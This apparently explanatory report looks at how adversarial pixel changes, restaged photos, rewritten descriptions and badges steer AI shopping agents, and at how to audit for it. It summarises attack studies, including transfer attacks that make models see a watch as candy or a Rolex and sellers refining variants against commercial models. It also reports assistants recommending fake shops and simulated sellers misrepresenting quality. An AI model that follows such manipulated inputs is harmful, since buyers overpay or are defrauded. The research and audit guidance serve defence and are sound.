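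Tiny changes to a photo can have a large combined effect because a photo contains so many values to change. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 colour values. Suppose for simplicity that each value affects the summary equally. If $n$ values change slightly in random directions, most of the changes cancel out and their total effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If every change pushes the summary the same way, the total effect grows with $n$, making it $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, or about 870 times when all the values in this picture change.

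Qian and Kang (2026) saw a similar difference in a shopping test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*. Random noise raised one agent's rate of choosing the wrong product from 4% to 7%, while computed changes of the same maximum size raised it to 82%.

Many companies train their models on similar pictures and captions, so the models produce similar summaries. An image that misleads freely available models may therefore also mislead a private one that the attacker has never inspected, an effect researchers call transfer.

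### The candy watch

In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a product's photo but knows nothing about the target model's inner workings or the user's conversation. The attacker alters the photo using public image models and relies on the effect transferring to the target model.

To test Atlas, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's photo with the altered image of the candy watch. They then asked Atlas which of the first three watches to buy as a luxury watch. Atlas chose the candy watch because it looked "more premium". This was a single demonstration with no success rate, and an agent choosing at random would have picked the candy watch a third of the time. The researchers replaced only the photo, so the text beside it presumably still described a real smart watch.

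The researchers also showed pairs of product photos to Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. All six models preferred a $440 Casio to a $50 watch, but they switched to the $50 watch when its photo was altered to look to the models like a $10,000 Rolex. In another test, the researchers made an Apple Watch look to the models like candy, and most of them switched to a cheaper Samsung. This second attack is harder in a real shop, because a seller cannot normally replace a rival's photo.

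The researchers chose these pairs by hand, so their larger test with celebrity photos gives a better idea of how reliable the method is. Across 90 altered photos, four models failed to recognise the real person 84% to 96% of the time, but they named the person the researchers intended only 22% to 54% of the time. If the same holds for products, a seller can easily make a watch unrecognisable but has much less control over what the agent mistakes it for.

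Readable text around a doctored photo makes the attack less effective. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photo in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. A shop page also has a readable title and price beside the photo, so a seller trying to sell candy as an Apple Watch would probably have to give it a false title too, which people could see.

### Tests on mock shop pages

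Qian and Kang's April 2026 study tested whether a doctored photo could override a price. Each of their 200 mock pages, modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, offered one item for $10 to $50 and another for $200 to $2,000. The agent had to buy the cheaper item. The researchers altered only the expensive item's photo, making its summary more like those of low-cost goods such as notebooks and plastic containers.

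Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, used a mock shop with five similar fashion products. Their attacker knows the page's general layout, but not where the doctored product will appear or which products will be beside it. The pixel changes draw the model's attention to the product's photo rather than disguising the product as something else.

The table shows how often each agent or model chose the attacker's product. In the rows marked "yes", the attacker could inspect the model's inner workings while preparing the photo.

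| Test | Agent or model | Could inspect it? | Original photo | Doctored photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Kang | Mobile-Agent-v2 | Yes | 4% | 82% |
| | AppAgent | Yes | 4% | 79% |
| | GPT-4o | No | 2% | 41% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 2% | 39% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 2% | 35% |
| Seip and Hein | Four open models (average) | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| | GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No | about 20% | about the same |

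Each successful manipulation in Qian and Kang's test would make the buyer overpay by at least $150. Some agents read the price correctly but justified it, for example by suggesting that a $499 item was a better-value package.

Qian and Kang's figure of 35% to 41% probably overstates the risk from a real seller. They assumed that the attacker knows where the product will appear on the screen. The three commercial models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single click, without opening a product page. The attack also depended on screenshots. In a preliminary check, its success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent also received the page's code, and to 13% when it received only the code. An agent that reads only code never sees the photo, so that 13% presumably reflects other mistakes.

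Seip and Hein's results are worrying mainly for agents built on open models, which companies can download and customise. The doctored photos worked almost as well on three of four customised versions as on the originals, even though the researchers had not used those versions to prepare them. On a mock accommodation site that showed prices and ratings, the photos raised the rate at which the four open models chose the attacker's listing from 11% to 51%.

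A high success rate in a simple test may not carry over to a shop page. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025), which uses an image generator to redraw the picture, reported 100% success on three open models that had to choose among several images. When Seip and Hein tried the method in their mock shop with different models, the redrawn products won 18% of choices, slightly fewer than the originals. Many of the redrawn pictures looked unnatural.

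### Editing the whole listing

*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who edits only their own listing and never tests the edits on the target system, a recommender that ranks items for each user but does not buy them. The seller uses public models to find features that stand out in both the picture and the text, then emphasises them by cropping the picture, adjusting its lighting, and deleting or reordering words. The edits contain no hidden pixel pattern, so they are closer to presentation edits than to adversarial images.

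The November 2026 study used nine short videos that a small research recommender, VIP5, had not placed in any test user's top 20. After the edits, the videos reached the top 20 for an average of 27% of users. For 14 beauty products, the share of users rose from zero to between 3% and 6%.

The 27% figure is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Fifteen rival methods raised the videos' exposure to between 15% and 20%, including two that only tampered with records of users' activity. Guan and colleagues deliberately chose items with no exposure, so any change could only help them. Their careful choice of features seems to account for about 8 to 10 of the 27 points. The same edits also gave items some exposure on a second small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, but the researchers did not test the edits on a live platform.

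Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* that words influenced shopping agents much more than hidden pixel changes did. On pages with eight products, GPT-4.1 chose the target product 67% of the time after they rewrote its description, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Doctoring the photo as well raised that only to 71%. Their rules for rewriting banned false information, so a seller could get most of the benefit without altering the photo or making false claims.

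In a separate test, the researchers changed only the photo. GPT-4.1 chose the target 19% of the time, up from 12%, and Qwen-2.5-VL chose it 25% of the time, up from 6.5%. The researchers had used an open Qwen model to plan the changes, which may partly explain the larger effect on Qwen.

### Would it work for a real seller?

A seller usually doesn't know which model a customer's agent runs on, and models differ widely in how easily they are fooled. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attempts to make small open models see a chosen target succeeded about 2% of the time on one model and more than 45% on another. Newer models may be harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack tried to mislead models about whether a picture matched its caption. It succeeded 69% of the time on small GPT-4.1 models and 33% to 47% of the time on small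 GPT-5 models.

Recent models still have this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes an altered photo of a panda that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog. The paper's examples are selected, so they don't show how often such photos work. A seller can also raise the chance of success by testing several versions on commercial models and uploading only the most effective one.

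A marketplace may compress or resize an uploaded photo, which can disturb the pixel pattern. In Qian and Kang's test, the success rate fell only from 82% to 72% after JPEG compression and to 68% after blurring. Seip and Hein saw larger drops, but recovered much of the loss from compression by accounting for it in advance. Screenshots of Zhang and colleagues' images still misled reverse image search. None of these researchers uploaded doctored photos to a live marketplace, so it is unknown how well the photos would work after a marketplace processed them.

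The changes are also sometimes visible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people judged about a third of the altered images to be manipulated, although that test allowed pixel changes twice as large as those in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. In the celebrity test, halving the usual limit on pixel changes made them harder to see, but the attack then almost never produced the intended name.

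An agent's explanation of its choice can also reveal the trick. After Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of worn-out shoes so that they would be identified as Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the pair for its "Air Jordan styling." A buyer who reads that explanation beside a picture of unbranded shoes has good reason to be suspicious, but one who has delegated the whole purchase may not notice the mismatch until the shoes arrive.

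Doctoring a photo need not take much time or new research. Qian and Kang's method took about 45 seconds per image on one data-centre chip, and Zhang and colleagues used techniques known for about a decade. The seller's greater concern is the risk of being caught committing fraud. A seller might blame faint grain on a poor camera or heavy compression, but a computed pattern that makes models misidentify the product has no honest purpose. The marketplace also has the uploaded file as evidence.

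Presentation edits are a much easier choice for most sellers. Cherep and colleagues showed with their plain edits that one short request to an image editor is enough. Everyone can see the new background or lighting, and the seller can truthfully say they wanted a nicer photo. Some of the plain edits misrepresented the product, but even then the seller could blame the editing software.

Doctored photos make more sense for a seller who plans to take orders for a few days and disappear before buyers complain. That seller has little reputation to lose and needs to fool only some agents.

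## Who gains from steering agents, and what do buyers lose?

Sellers of poor products and marketplaces that charge for prominent placement have the most to gain from steering agents. On plausible assumptions, a better photo could lead an agent to overlook a $20 price difference between two equally good watches, costing the average buyer about $2.45. Nobody has yet documented such losses in real purchases. The harm reported so far comes mostly from fake online shops, which AI assistants sometimes recommend.

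### When does good presentation become manipulation?

Sellers have always tried to make their goods look attractive, so a test for manipulation has to leave room for ordinary good presentation. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Is the content true?
2. Is it relevant to what the principal asked for?
3. Would the principal endorse its influence on the agent, if they knew about it?
4. Does it leave the principal worse off than the choice the agent would otherwise have made?

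Here is how they apply to the request for a waterproof watch under $80.

| Presentation | True? | Relevant? | Endorsed? | Buyer worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer photo showing the dial and water-resistance mark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Photo staged on a hiker's wrist at sunset | Yes, if the watch looks the same | Slightly, since it shows the size | For the size, yes; for the sunset, no | Only if it beats a better watch |
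| Orange background behind a worse watch | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If a seller knowingly shows something false, that is manipulation, and the other questions only affect how serious it is. True content is manipulative if the principal would reject its influence and ends up worse off because of it. The orange background meets both conditions, even though nothing on the page is false. Consumer law has its own definitions of unfairness.

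The staged photo is the hardest case because what the buyer loses depends on their needs and on the competing watches. Someone buying a gift may care how the watch looks on a wrist, so the photo helps, but someone who needs a watch for swimming learns nothing useful from a sunset. If the photo only changes which of two equally good watches the agent picks at the same price, the buyer loses nothing, though the other seller loses a sale.

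False content can also appear in the product image. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi. Researchers added false promotional cues to the image of the 15-pack, which agents had chosen least often. Its share of choices rose from 10% to 77%, although the text and the rest of the page stayed the same. When the page also showed a low rating for that pack, its share still reached 23%.

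### Who would steer an agent, and why?

The table sets out five threat models, meaning descriptions of who might exploit a weakness and what they have to work with.

| Who | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Payoff | Likely restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller testing images | Own photos and text | Tests on public models | One request per edit, a few hundred per test | More sales of a sound product | Returns and complaints if photos mislead |
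| Seller of inferior goods | Own photos and text | Tests on public models, plus rivals' listings | About the same, plus refunds | Sales the product would not win on merit | Bad reviews, removal from the marketplace |
| Marketplace selling prominence | Order, size and badges of all listings | Records of what agents actually buy | Small changes to existing software | Fees from competing sellers | Buyers and sellers leaving, regulators |
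| Agent provider paid by sellers | The agent's instructions and final choice | The user's requests and past purchases | Little technical work, but a risk to trust | Commissions or advertising fees | Users leaving, bad publicity |
| Outright fraudster | Every part of a fake shop | How to copy a brand and get found | Hours of work per shop | The full payment, perhaps card details | Site takedowns, blocked payments |

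The marketplace is in the strongest position of the five. It can learn from real purchases, while sellers have to guess which agents their customers use. It also controls the badge that influences agents most. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a product with the "Overall Pick" badge could cost 92% more and Claude Sonnet 4 would still buy it as often. The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

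Sellers of inferior goods may profit more from buying a few fake reviews to raise their ratings than from restaging a photo, though fake reviews are more clearly dishonest. In the same estimates, an extra 0.1 stars was worth a price increase of about a quarter with Gemini, a third with Claude and two-thirds with GPT-4.1.

An agent provider can steer purchases without changing any page, because it controls the software that makes the choice. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of advertising on AI platforms, describes the provider's dilemma. A more capable assistant understands its users' needs better, which makes its advertising more valuable. But a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, and users who suspect this may trust the assistant less.

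Users can resist some of this influence with a short prompt, if they know to use one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the effect in all of them. The prompt did not solve the problem for harmful sponsored products.

Reputation restrains sellers who plan to stay in business, but it may not restrain them enough. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had GPT-4o play both sellers and buyers. The simulated sellers misrepresented product quality when only ratings restrained them, but did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit they would lose if it proved false. Lei and colleagues also cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site, which suggests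 that reputation does little to restrain a seller who is about to leave.

### How easily can a seller find an edit that works?

Allouah and colleagues tested this with text instead of photos. They ran 200 trials with eight products, then picked one that had made at least some sales. A second AI model received a screenshot, the product's features and every product's share of sales, and rewrote the chosen product's description. The instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same shuffled positions, so only the description had changed.

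After a rewrite, one mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But across eight product categories and three models, three-quarters of the rewrites produced no statistically significant change. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

Some of the apparent failures may have slightly increased the product's share. With 200 trials per version, a gain of less than roughly 6 to 9 points is hard to distinguish from chance for a product that starts with a share of 12% to 25%. The test was also a single attempt, whereas a seller could try several rewrites and keep the best.

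The results do not show how many of these gains came from manipulation. A rewritten description might win because it adds that the mousepad is washable, or because a certain phrase happens to make GPT-4.1 more likely to choose the product. An informed buyer would probably welcome the first influence and reject the second.

Sellers without a research team may find it hard to learn what works. According to *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026), commercial tools already track how often ChatGPT and Perplexity mention a brand. They don't track individual products or show which change caused a gain, so a seller could easily pay for edits that do nothing. A real gain may not last either. The Gemini 2.5 Flash update that changed which row the model chose most often also substantially shifted market shares in the mock shop.

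### How much could a better photo cost a buyer?

Suppose two different watches suit the buyer equally well. One costs $55 and has a plain photo. The other costs $75 and has a restaged photo that raises its utility for the agent by 0.5, about as much as an orange background did for OpenAI's agent. Suppose also that the agent responds to price as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the mock shop, with $\beta_p=-1.623$, and that no other difference between the watches affects its choice.

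The formula used earlier for page positions gives the price difference that the photo can hide:

$$\lambda=e^{0.5/1.623}\approx1.36,\qquad \$55\times1.36\approx\$75.$$

The agent is therefore equally likely to choose either watch, although one costs $20 more. If it picks the more expensive one, the buyer loses $20.

The better photo costs buyers an average of about $2.45 per purchase, not the full $20, because the agent would sometimes have bought the expensive watch anyway. In this model, it does so 38% of the time with a plain photo and 50% of the time with the better one, which raises the average buyer's loss from about $7.55 to $10.

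If each watch costs its seller $40, the better photo has these effects over 1,000 purchases:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Sales moving to the expensive watch | 122 |
| Profit of its seller | +$4,270 |
| Profit of the cheaper watch's seller | −$1,830 |
| Total paid by buyers | +$2,440 |

More than half of the winning seller's extra profit comes from buyers, and the rest comes from the other seller.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The figure of 0.5 could be too high for a real shop, since small photo improvements had little effect on full results pages. If the photo added only 0.1, it would hide about $3.50. Instructions matter too. Kim and colleagues told models to shop on a tight budget, and with the most price-sensitive of these, a photo worth 0.5 would hide only about $5. Without such an instruction, the $80 limit might be the only effective protection against overpaying.

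The example also assumes that the two watches are different models. When Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except for price, newer agents usually chose the cheapest. GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time when the saving was small. Agents make costly mistakes more easily when a price difference could plausibly reflect a difference in quality.

Honest ratings would limit the damage. By the same estimates for Claude, a photo worth 0.5 can offset a $20 higher price but a rating only about 0.1 stars lower. A seller whose watch has clearly worse reviews would need a much stronger trick.

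### What if every seller optimises?

If every seller makes an equally effective edit, the advantage disappears. In the choice model, adding the same amount $a$ to every product's utility changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{U_j+a}}{\sum_k e^{U_k+a}}=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

Sellers have good reason to keep editing their photos. In the earlier example of eight identical watches, the one with the brighter photo loses its extra sales once the other seven match it. But if one seller doesn't edit its photo and the other seven do, its share of sales falls from 12.5% to 8%.

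Competing through photo edits costs little because plain edits are cheap, and buyers might even benefit if the new photos are clearer. But the edits are unlikely to work equally well for every seller, because some products photograph better than others and some sellers can afford more testing. Once every watch is shown against a sunset, sellers looking for another advantage may be tempted to add features that the product lacks.

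*Toolflation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a market for software tools, where sellers' AI agents distort the market by optimising listings without being asked. A seller that hands its listings to an AI agent might therefore start competing in this way without deciding to.

Position is different because only four of the eight products can be in the top row. If every seller wants those places, the marketplace can auction them. Suppose the $75 watch earns its seller $35 per sale, and a sponsored place in the top row raises its chance of being chosen from 10% to 25%, as the mock-shop estimates suggest for Claude. The place would then be worth up to $5.25 to the seller each time an agent views the page, or $21 per watch sold.

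Sellers competing for those places could lose much of their gain to the marketplace. They would then have to accept lower profits or raise their prices. A fee on each sale is easy to pass on, so buyers, including those who shop without an agent, would probably pay at least part of it.

### How sellers respond when agents save people money

Sellers can also change their prices and fees. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, October 2026) simulates a car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all run by language models. The study concerns fees rather than images, but it shows how much of a buyer's saving can disappear once sellers react.

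Each seller charged about $70 a day, less than its costs, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other, up to $12, was for an add-on the seller had preselected, which an assistant could cancel online. Half of the renters received an assistant. The researchers compared each market with an otherwise identical run without assistants, first with fixed sellers and then with sellers that could adapt.

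When sellers did not adapt, assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. After sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. The sellers raised their daily rates by an average of $4.40 and lowered their fees, recovering about half of the fee income they had lost. Of the remaining $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 arose because users with assistants almost always booked a car, while some users without them paid $120 for taxis.

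Those savings did not clearly come at the expense of renters without assistants, whose spending rose by only $0.38 a day, well within the margin of error. This result depended on the sellers' behaviour. Unassisted renters paid $3.60 more when fixed rules replaced the language models, and $4.70 less when a different family of models was used in every role.

Sellers could also obstruct assistants by requiring a phone call to cancel the add-on. Assisted renters then cancelled in time on 13% of rentals, compared with 97% without that requirement. Few of the simulated sellers did this, but real companies might do it more often.

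The simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, while field research cited by Huang and Xiao found that only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a software licence. The dollar amounts may therefore not apply to real renters. But the general lesson for photos is that a saving or a defence that works against today's sellers may lose some of its value once they respond.

Better agents could raise some prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models firms competing for buyers who give quality too little weight because of what catches their attention. An agent that weighs quality correctly chooses the best product at any given set of prices. But a firm with a better product then has less need to compete on price and may charge more, so who benefits depends on how firms change their prices.

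Sellers may also learn how much each buyer would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer agent a description of a customer but no budget and had it discuss headphones with a seller's agent. The descriptions suggested spending limits between $50 and $500. Another model estimated those limits from the conversations. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for each dollar increase in the intended limit, and the average error was $48.

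When the agent instead received a budget figure and instructions to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. A detailed description helps an agent choose well, but the agent's questions can then reveal what the customer can afford. Nobody in the experiment used these estimates to set prices, but the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices.

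### What has happened in real markets?

Fake shops are the best-documented problem. On November 26, 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that scammers use AI to copy real shops and that agents often cannot tell the copies from the originals. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), which covers the same research, reported that the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands. The fakes copied logos, product photos and descriptions, and a scammer could build one in hours.

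Podqi, a company that looks for intellectual property violations, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. More than 18% of the 6,795 answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Perplexity, for instance, sent people looking for Stussy clothing to a copy of the brand's shop and called it the official site.

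The risk to shoppers is lower than that 18%, which presumably also counts invalid addresses where nobody could buy anything. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When an answer included a risky shop, the assistant recommended it 57% of the time and warned against it 9% of the time. If the three assistants gave similar numbers of answers, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop.

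Other counts are lower still. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 AI responses about the login pages of banks and retail brands. Podqi's questions included some about regional websites, and these were especially likely to produce risky answers. Both companies work on detecting this kind of abuse, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it.

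Fake shops can be profitable even if assistants rarely recommend them, because they are cheap to build in large numbers. McCarty Carino (2026) reports that Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated websites in 2025 that impersonated almost 200 brands.

None of this shows that agents chose the fake shops because of their appearance. Podqi tested recommendations, not purchases, and an assistant can find a fake shop through its text or web address without viewing any photos. The copied photos may matter more when an agent or a person opens the page and decides whether the shop is real.

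ABC News identified dozens of online retailers that used AI-generated images and videos to pose as struggling craftspeople or small businesses and charge more for lower-quality goods. The investigation documented deception of human customers, but the same images might also influence agents.

Higher prices alone are weaker evidence of steering. *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a study in which the same products cost 21.6% more on average in Google's AI Mode than in its ordinary search. That gap could arise without steering if AI Mode shows fewer sellers or misses cheaper offers.

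Advertising aimed directly at agents has begun to appear. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver advertisements through MCP, a standard that lets AI models use outside software. These servers let companies pay for influence without changing how a product looks.

No public case yet shows a seller tuning product photos to mislead shopping agents, or a marketplace rearranging its pages to exploit them. Outsiders would struggle to spot either practice, because a restaged photo looks like ordinary marketing and only the marketplace can see its full sales records. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is doing either.

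## How can manipulation of an agent be detected?

Controlled tests can show that editing a product's presentation changes what an agent chooses, if they use enough runs and enough different products. Detecting an attempt to manipulate a particular purchase is harder, because most of the warning signs also appear when every seller is honest. Proving that a seller meant to mislead agents usually requires records that the agent never sees.

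### A basic audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an orange background makes an agent buy worse watches. The test could go like this:

1. Save a results page so that prices, ratings and descriptions stay fixed.
2. Make a copy in which one listing has an orange background and nothing else differs.
3. Shuffle the products in every run, and give each product the orange background equally often.
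4. Run the agent many times on both versions with the same request.
5. Compare how often it chooses a product with and without the background.
6. Repeat the test on pages with a known best buy, and calculate the buyer's loss.

Random shuffling can leave some products near the top more often than others. Kim and colleagues avoided this on their store shelves with a Latin square, a set of 12 arrangements in which each of 12 products occupies each position exactly once. An auditor can edit a page without the shop's help by using software such as Cherep and colleagues' ABxLab.

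Even a balanced test can mislead if the auditor looks only at the average. *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes a screenshot test with two products, one of which had an improved picture. At equal prices, the model always chose the product that came first. Each product came first half the time, so the one with the improved picture won exactly 50% of choices. The test could not measure the picture's effect because position decided every choice, so the 50% result does not show that the model was indifferent to the picture. Reporting the results for each position separately would expose this problem.

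Choice probabilities near 100% also reveal little about how strongly a cue affects the model, so the same researchers raised the price of the product with the marketing cue until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, six of their test conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premiums that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the six was a neutral factual sentence, which a premium of about 2% cancelled out. An audit of orange backgrounds should therefore also test a dull background for comparison.

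The last step needs a page where the auditor knows which product is best. Otherwise the auditor can show that choices changed, but not that anyone lost money. The simplest version offers two identical watches, one for $55 and one for $75. Suppose the agent buys the expensive watch in 10% of runs normally and in 22% when that watch has an orange background (invented figures). The buyer's average loss rises from $2 to $4.40, so the background costs the buyer an average of $2.40 per purchase.

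### How many runs are enough?

An agent's choices vary from run to run, so a small test can easily miss a real effect. To detect a change in choice probability from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each version of the page needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a change from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 385 runs. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so about 390 runs per version is a sensible minimum.

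Yu and colleagues used 50 runs for each version of each page. On a single page, a test with that many runs reliably detects only changes of a little over 25 percentage points or more. It would miss a 13-point gain, like the one their orange background produced with OpenAI's agent, about three times out of four. Averaging over five pages, as they did, raises the chance of detecting such a gain to about 85% if the effect is similar on every page.

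Testing dozens of edits makes false alarms more likely. Yu and colleagues compared 48 versions with the original, using a 5% significance threshold for each. If none of the edits had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. The tests also share one set of runs of the original page, so if the original happens to do badly in those runs, all 48 edits look better than they are.

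One solution is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 48 edits, this raises the number of runs needed per version from about 390 to about 840. Another approach, which takes fewer runs, is to screen all the edits briefly and then test the most promising ones again on fresh runs. The second test matters because the biggest effects in a first round are usually partly luck. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) repeated the four simulated hotel-market cases in which marketplace rules had seemed to help most. The average gain fell from 229 units to about 38 and was no longer statistically significant.

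More runs also cannot make up for too few products. If an edit's true effect varies between products with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and an audit spreads $n$ runs per version evenly over $k$ products, the standard error of the average effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the average effect and $\tau$ are both 10 points. With 390 runs per version spread over six products, the standard error is 5.4 points, too large to detect the effect reliably. Spreading the same number of runs over 65 products reduces it to 3.8 points.

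A cue's effect can vary widely between pairs of products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* used 1,152 trials per cue but only six pairs of products in each category. The price premium that cancelled out one best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26%, depending on the pair.

### Fixed lists and searches

An auditor can test a fixed list of edits or use software to search for edits that work. A fixed list makes it easy to compare agents and to repeat the audit when a model changes. Repeating the audit regularly is important because Allouah and colleagues found that upgrades within the same model family can change which products an agent buys.

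But a list covers only weaknesses that someone has thought of. Cherep and colleagues argue in *Visual Persuasion* that even a huge collection of ordinary photos might not vary in the ways that matter to a model. Their search avoids this problem by building on whichever edits the model prefers. An auditor who searches with one model should also test the results on others, as Cherep and colleagues did, in case the edits merely exploit a quirk of that model.

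Testing an agent on a list of common edits can show how much ordinary differences between listings affect it. A search for the most effective edits shows how much a determined seller could sway the agent, so its results are weak evidence about a typical shop. An auditor also has to check that the search hasn't altered the product itself.

Neither approach can prove that an agent is safe. If an agent resists a trick in all 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A search that finds no working trick shows only that the search method failed within its budget.

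### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Even a large audit can give the wrong result if it changes two things at once. Zhu and Chang had small Qwen2.5 models negotiate hotel bookings with and without two marketplace rules. One rule blocked questions about the buyer's budget and alternatives, and the other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic package. At first, the rules appeared to raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 87.4 units with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 35.0 with the 3-billion model and 28.8 with the 14-billion model.

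However, the offers also had a different format when the rules applied. Buyers could then pick extras one by one, whereas without the rules they had to accept or reject a whole package. When Zhu and Chang used the same format and choice procedure throughout, the differences became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Only the −13.9 difference was statistically significant.

An auditor can test whether photos influence a shopping agent by covering them on an otherwise identical page. This is a cleaner test than comparing an agent that views screenshots with one that reads structured product data, because that switch also changes how badges appear. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, this change altered the badges' effect, so an auditor could easily attribute to photos a difference that badges caused.

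Kim and colleagues similarly painted products grey in photos of real shelves and left the letter labels in place. Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45% of the time, compared with the 9% expected if it had chosen evenly. Someone who tested only the original photos could have attributed much of that preference to the product.

Zhu and Chang also checked whether their simulated sellers behaved like real ones. Telling the sellers to pursue profit more aggressively reduced their average profit from 57.5 to 33.8 units. The test was very small, but it gives a reason to doubt that "self-interested" models in a simulated market behave like real businesses.

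A later test used simple programs with known behaviour in place of the models. Buyers gained 44 units from the rules whether sellers charged as much as possible or forced wasteful extras on them. But the combined gains of buyers and sellers fell by 24.5 units when sellers charged as much as possible and rose by 18.7 when they forced extras, a difference that measuring only buyers' gains would have missed.

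A shopping audit can use known cases in the same way. Comparing a page with an exact copy should show no effect, while halving the price of one of two identical watches should show a large one. If either check fails, the auditor should fix the test before drawing conclusions about photos.

Zhu and Chang call a result invalid when the test has a known design flaw and inconclusive when the data are too weak. Neither label means there is no effect. An audit that finds no significant effect of a photo in 50 runs is usually inconclusive, though a seller or agent provider might prefer to present it as reassuring.

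A sound test can still differ from real shopping. *ShoppingComp* (2025) describes a striking gap between shopping agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real use, and notes that real requests usually combine several requirements. Agents seem harder to sway when a request is specific, so tests that ask for the "best" laptop may exaggerate the risk for people who explain what they need. Competition between AI systems can also change results. In Kim, Salemi and colleagues' *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), the ranking of systems on the same factual questions changed once simulated users could switch from one system to another.

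### Warning signs during a purchase

An agent making a real purchase can run a few quick checks before it pays, although it cannot run hundreds of trials and does not know the best option in advance.

An agent can check for manipulation by repeating the comparison with the products in a different order or with the pictures hidden. A different answer is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. If an agent picks watch A 60% of the time and watch B 40% of the time, two identical runs will disagree 48% of the time. The agent therefore also has to repeat the comparison on the original page, to see how often its answer changes when the page doesn't.

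Suppose an agent compares watches A and B five times with pictures and five times without, and it picks A every time with pictures and B every time without. If the pictures made no difference, the chance of a split that extreme would be under 1%. If the agent instead picked A four times with pictures and once without, the chance would be about 20%, so it would need more runs to tell whether the pictures affect its choice.

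Even a consistent change in the agent's choice does not prove manipulation, because the photo may show that the dial is easy to read, which the product data omit. A change after reordering cannot come from the products themselves, but it may only mean that they are closely matched. When Cherep and colleagues edited competing pictures to a common style, models changed their answers with the order more often, probably because the options differed less.

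The agent can also compare the picture with the structured product data. Text-recognition software could detect a false best-seller badge, like those on the Diet Pepsi image in *Who Pays the Price?*, and the agent could then check the product record and find no matching entry. Comparing picture and data could also catch a watch photographed under water but listed as only splash-proof, or a photo that a model identifies as an Apple Watch beside a title for a candy watch.

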